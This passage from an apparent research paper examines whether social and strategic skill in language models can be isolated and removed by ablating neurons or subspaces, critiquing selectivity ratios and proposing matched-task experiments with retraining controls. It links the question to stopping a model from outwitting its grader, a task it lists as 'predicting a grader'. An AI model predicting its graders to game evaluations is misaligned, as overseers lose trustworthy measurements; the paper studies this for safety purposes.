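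Researchers could also miss a dissociation by looking at single neurons. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained small recurrent networks, which process an input one step at a time, on 11 tasks. They compared two tasks that have no computation in common: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. In networks with one common type of neuron, disabling the neurons that seemed specialised for each task gave a score of 0.00 on an index of double dissociation. They then looked for subspaces, which are sets of directions that can each involve many neurons. To disable a subspace they replaced the activations h with

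h′ = Q⁻¹DQh

where Q is a learned matrix that converts the activations to new coordinates, D sets the coordinates for one task to zero, and Q⁻¹ converts the result back. The index rose to 0.37 when Q could only rotate the coordinates and to 0.47 when it could also stretch and skew them within limits.

Jamaa and colleagues found no units on which theory of mind especially depended, but a subspace for it could still have existed. A flexible search for subspaces, however, may find separations that mean little. To guard against this, researchers could run the same search on two random halves of one task, where it should find no separation. The evidence from language models is also less direct than the evidence from the recurrent networks. Saha and colleagues separated syntax from meaning in language models, but evaluated the result by checking which sentences lay close together in each subspace.

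### Testing the removal claim

A model that lost the skill, kept its general ability and did not regain the skill after brief retraining would be evidence against the removal claim. Failed attempts to produce such a model can make the claim more likely but can't prove it, since an untried method might succeed.

How brief the retraining should be depends on how quickly a model without the skill would learn it. After pruning a toy network, Michaud and colleagues therefore retrained it on the composite task alone for 1,000 steps, too few to learn that task from scratch. If the network recovered, the pruning must have left part of the mechanism for the task intact. But that part could have been only the mechanism for computing the simple parities, without the step that combines them. Similarly, a model that quickly relearns to negotiate may have kept only its general skills.

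Retraining therefore counts as brief if it is too short to teach the skill to a comparison model that has the general skills but never learned the social ones. If the treated model recovers the skill within that time, the removal only suppressed it. If it needs as long as the comparison model, the removal erased the skill, even if both models learn it within a day.

### Why the selectivity ratio misleads

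Researchers often summarise a removal by its selectivity, the loss on the target tasks divided by the loss on other tasks:

selectivity = L_target / L_other

A ratio can be high even when most of the skill remains. In the study by Han and colleagues, disabling social neurons lowered scores by 7.9 points on other social tasks and 2.0 points on the rest, a ratio of 4.0. But the models had solved about four in five of the social problems beforehand, and guessing would solve one in four, so most of the skill was still there after the loss. Disabling the physical reasoning neurons gave nearly the same ratio, 3.9, with twice the loss.

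The ratio also changed when Han and colleagues disabled more neurons. This table shows the results for Qwen2.5-32B, averaged over all four domains.

| Neurons disabled | Loss on tasks in the same domain | Loss on tasks in other domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 15.0 points | 1.2 points | 12.9 |
| 0.1% | 18.3 points | 2.0 points | 9.0 |
| 1% | 29.0 points | 6.2 points | 4.7 |
| 5% | 43.0 points | 16.6 points | 2.6 |

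If the first ratio had held, a 43-point loss would have come with a drop of only 3.3 points in the other domains. The actual drop was five times that. We therefore can't learn much about how far removing the whole skill would lower scores in other domains by ablating only a few of the most specialised neurons.

The choice of comparison tasks can change the ratio just as much. When Wu and colleagues altered Llama-3-8B, its accuracy on false beliefs about a container's contents fell by 34 points. On control stories from the same test, accuracy fell by 1 point when the container's label was correct, which gives a ratio of 34, and by 13 points when the character knew what was inside, which gives a ratio of 2.6. When the container was open, accuracy rose by 8 points, which gives a negative ratio that can't be interpreted.

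The result of a removal test also depends on how the neurons are disabled. Han and colleagues avoided zeros in their main analysis because a zero can lie outside a neuron's normal range and do damage unrelated to its function. They used misleading activations instead, so their result partly measures how easily the model can be fooled. For language neurons in Qwen2.5-32B, the ratio was 49 with misleading activations, 12 with zeros and 10 with averages. A removal test is meant to show what the model can do without the neurons, so it should use zeros or averages, preferably both.

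It would be more informative to choose a large target loss in advance, increase the intervention until it reaches that loss, and report the general cost at that point. Drawing a straight line between the last two rows of the table gives a general cost of about 14 points at a target loss of 40. Because tasks differ in how often a guess succeeds, the target should be a share of the margin above chance:

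share lost = (before − after) / (before − chance)

A fall in accuracy from 70 to 60 percent removes half the margin above chance on a question with two options, but only a seventh of it if guessing never works. A reasonable target would be to remove 80 percent of that margin. A method that can't reach this target has not removed the skill, even if its ratio is good.

### The decisive experiment

An experiment that tests both claims needs to pair each strategic task with a task that makes similar demands but doesn't require reasoning about other minds. The strategic task could be a hidden-role game, in which some players secretly work against the group and the others try to identify them.

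| Strategic task | What the model does | Matched task without minds |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | Finds the lowest offer that another player will accept | Finds the lowest bid that a program with a fixed, hidden limit will accept |
| Hidden-role game | Works out from conflicting statements which player is lying | Works out from conflicting readings which sensor is faulty |
| Predicting a grader | Chooses the draft that a person with known views will prefer | Chooses the program that will pass more of a known set of tests |

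Researchers would adjust each pair until an intact model does equally well on both tasks. The prompts should be equally long and need about the same number of steps, and the answers should use the same words. The tasks also have to be new. Tsvilodub and colleagues warn that public benchmarks may have been in the training data of recent models, and a model that remembers the answers doesn't need the skill. The experiment would have five stages:

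1. Train two models at each of at least three sizes, the largest at least ten times as big as the smallest. One model reads ordinary text. The other reads text without material about people, topped up with other text so that both models use the same amount of computation.
2. Use simpler social tasks, such as questions about false beliefs and irony, to find the relevant parts of the ordinary model. Disable more and more of them, and repeat this with several removal methods. Keep the strategic tasks out of this stage.
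3. As controls, disable equally many random parts, and equally many parts selected in the same way with tasks about sensors, programs and outdated records.
4. Test every version on the strategic tasks, the matched tasks and a broad set of general tasks that includes long ones. Do this once with immediate answers and once with long written reasoning.
5. Retrain the treated model and the filtered model on the same social text, and compare how fast they improve.

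The random control shows how much disabling a random set of parts of the same size hurts performance. One random draw isn't enough, and Jamaa and colleagues made 15 for each model. The non-social control shows whether the effect is specific to reasoning about minds. If disabling the parts for finding faulty sensors hurts performance in the hidden-role game as much as disabling the social parts does, the model probably finds faulty sensors and plays the game in much the same way.

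Testing models of different sizes matters because a result from a small model might not hold for a large one. A larger network has more room for what it has learned, so crowding may entangle its skills less.

The scoring method can also change the result. Jamaa and colleagues had the models write an answer, whereas Tsvilodub and colleagues compared the probabilities a model gave to the possible answers. A damaged model might rank the right answer first and still fail to write it in the required form, so the experiment should use both methods.

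The filtered models would be the most expensive part, since each requires a complete training run and a filter that can recognise text about people. Researchers could run the rest without them, but would have no good standard for judging how fast the skill returns.

### What each result would show

The two claims can fail separately, and some results would leave one of them undecided.

| Result | Composition claim | Removal claim |
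|---|---|---|
| Parts specific to social tasks work out what others believe and will do | Against | Undecided |
| Matched tasks need nearly all the parts that social tasks need | For | Undecided |
| The treated model fails the strategic tasks even with long reasoning, keeps its general ability, and relearns no faster than the filtered model | Undecided | Against |
| Every method does broad damage before the skill is gone, though the same methods remove other skills cleanly | Weakly for | For, unless a better method turns up |
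| The skill returns when the model can reason in writing | For | Undecided, because the removal was incomplete |
| The filtered model matches the ordinary one on general tasks and, once it knows the rules, on strategic tasks | For | For |
| The filtered model matches the ordinary one on general tasks but fails the strategic ones | Weakly against | Weakly against |

The comparison with other skills in the fourth row is necessary because a crude removal method may damage a model whatever it removes. If removing chess openings or Spanish does as much general harm, the harm comes from the method. The last row gives only weak evidence against the removal claim, because never learning a skill differs from losing it. A model could manage without social text in training, but if it were trained on that text, it could still come to rely on its social skill in everything else it does.

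### How the argument could become impossible to refute

No experiment can refute the argument if its defenders classify every ability a model keeps as general and every ability it loses as not truly strategic. Suppose an engineer tries to remove a model's social skill, and the model can still bargain over a price. A defender can say that the removal failed. If the model can no longer bargain but proves theorems and writes software as well as before, the defender can say that the engineer removed only some conversational habits, and that real strategic competence is the general planning ability the model still has.

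Critics can use the same trick. If a removal damages translation, they can call translation a social skill because a translator has to consider the reader, and then the damage no longer counts as a loss of general ability.

The composition claim has a version of this problem. When someone finds a component that serves only social tasks, a defender can suggest that it also serves some nonsocial task nobody has tested. Critics can answer evidence of sharing by saying that a model uses social machinery to find faulty sensors, treating them as liars. That reply fails under the definition used here, because a component that serves both social and nonsocial tasks is shared whatever we call it.

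Some definitions make the argument impossible to refute by experiment. Michaud and colleagues suggest that models may be so general because they have learned a large collection of task-specific circuits, or because their intelligence comes from a single unified algorithm. If strategic competence is defined as that single algorithm, the removal claim is true by definition, but it no longer has any bearing on whether an engineer can stop a model from outwitting its grader.

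Researchers would therefore have to publish several definitions before they begin:

- **The tasks.** People with no stake in the result should sort the tasks into strategic and general ones. Tasks they disagree about, such as translation, should count as neither.
- **The skill.** The definition should depend on what the model can do. Tsvilodub and colleagues point out that even people may use cheap heuristics instead of explicit reasoning about minds. If the definition demanded such reasoning, a defender could dismiss any loss as the loss of a mere heuristic.
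- **The models.** The removal claim might hold for ordinarily trained models and fail for models that engineers trained to keep their skills apart. A success with one kind does not refute a claim about the other.
- **The parts.** Neurons, attention heads and subspaces can give different answers about the same model, so the composition claim has to specify which it means.
- **The thresholds.** For example, the skill is gone if 80 percent of the margin above chance is gone. A general loss of less than 5 percent of the margin then counts against the removal claim, a loss of more than 20 percent counts for it, and anything between is undecided.
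- **The limits.** These are the amount of retraining and the length of written reasoning that each model gets.

The exact thresholds are partly arbitrary, and both sides could reasonably argue for different ones, as long as they do so before seeing the results.

### How the existing studies score

The table applies the main criteria to studies of social skill and to the most informative studies that removed other abilities. It has no column for strategic tasks because none of these studies tested whether a model could choose actions by predicting another agent's response. A dash means the criterion doesn't apply, usually because the researchers traced a mechanism without trying to remove anything, or removed something other than social skill.

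| Study | Matched tasks without minds | Method includes shared parts | Control ablation | Most of the target skill lost | General cost measured | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prakash and colleagues | No | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Sahin | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Steele and colleagues | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Wu and colleagues | No | No | Random | In some models | Yes | No |
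| Jamaa and colleagues | Only to select units | No | Random and arithmetic | No | No | No |
| Tsvilodub and colleagues | Only to select units | No | Least responsive units | No | Partly | No |
| Han and colleagues | No | No | Other domains | No | Yes | No |
| AlKhamissi and colleagues (social expert) | No | No | Other experts | Unclear | Yes | No |
| Michaud and colleagues (parity) | – | – | No | In some networks | One other task family | Yes |
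| Shilov and colleagues (biology) | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jin and colleagues (hazardous biology) | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes, on ordinary data |
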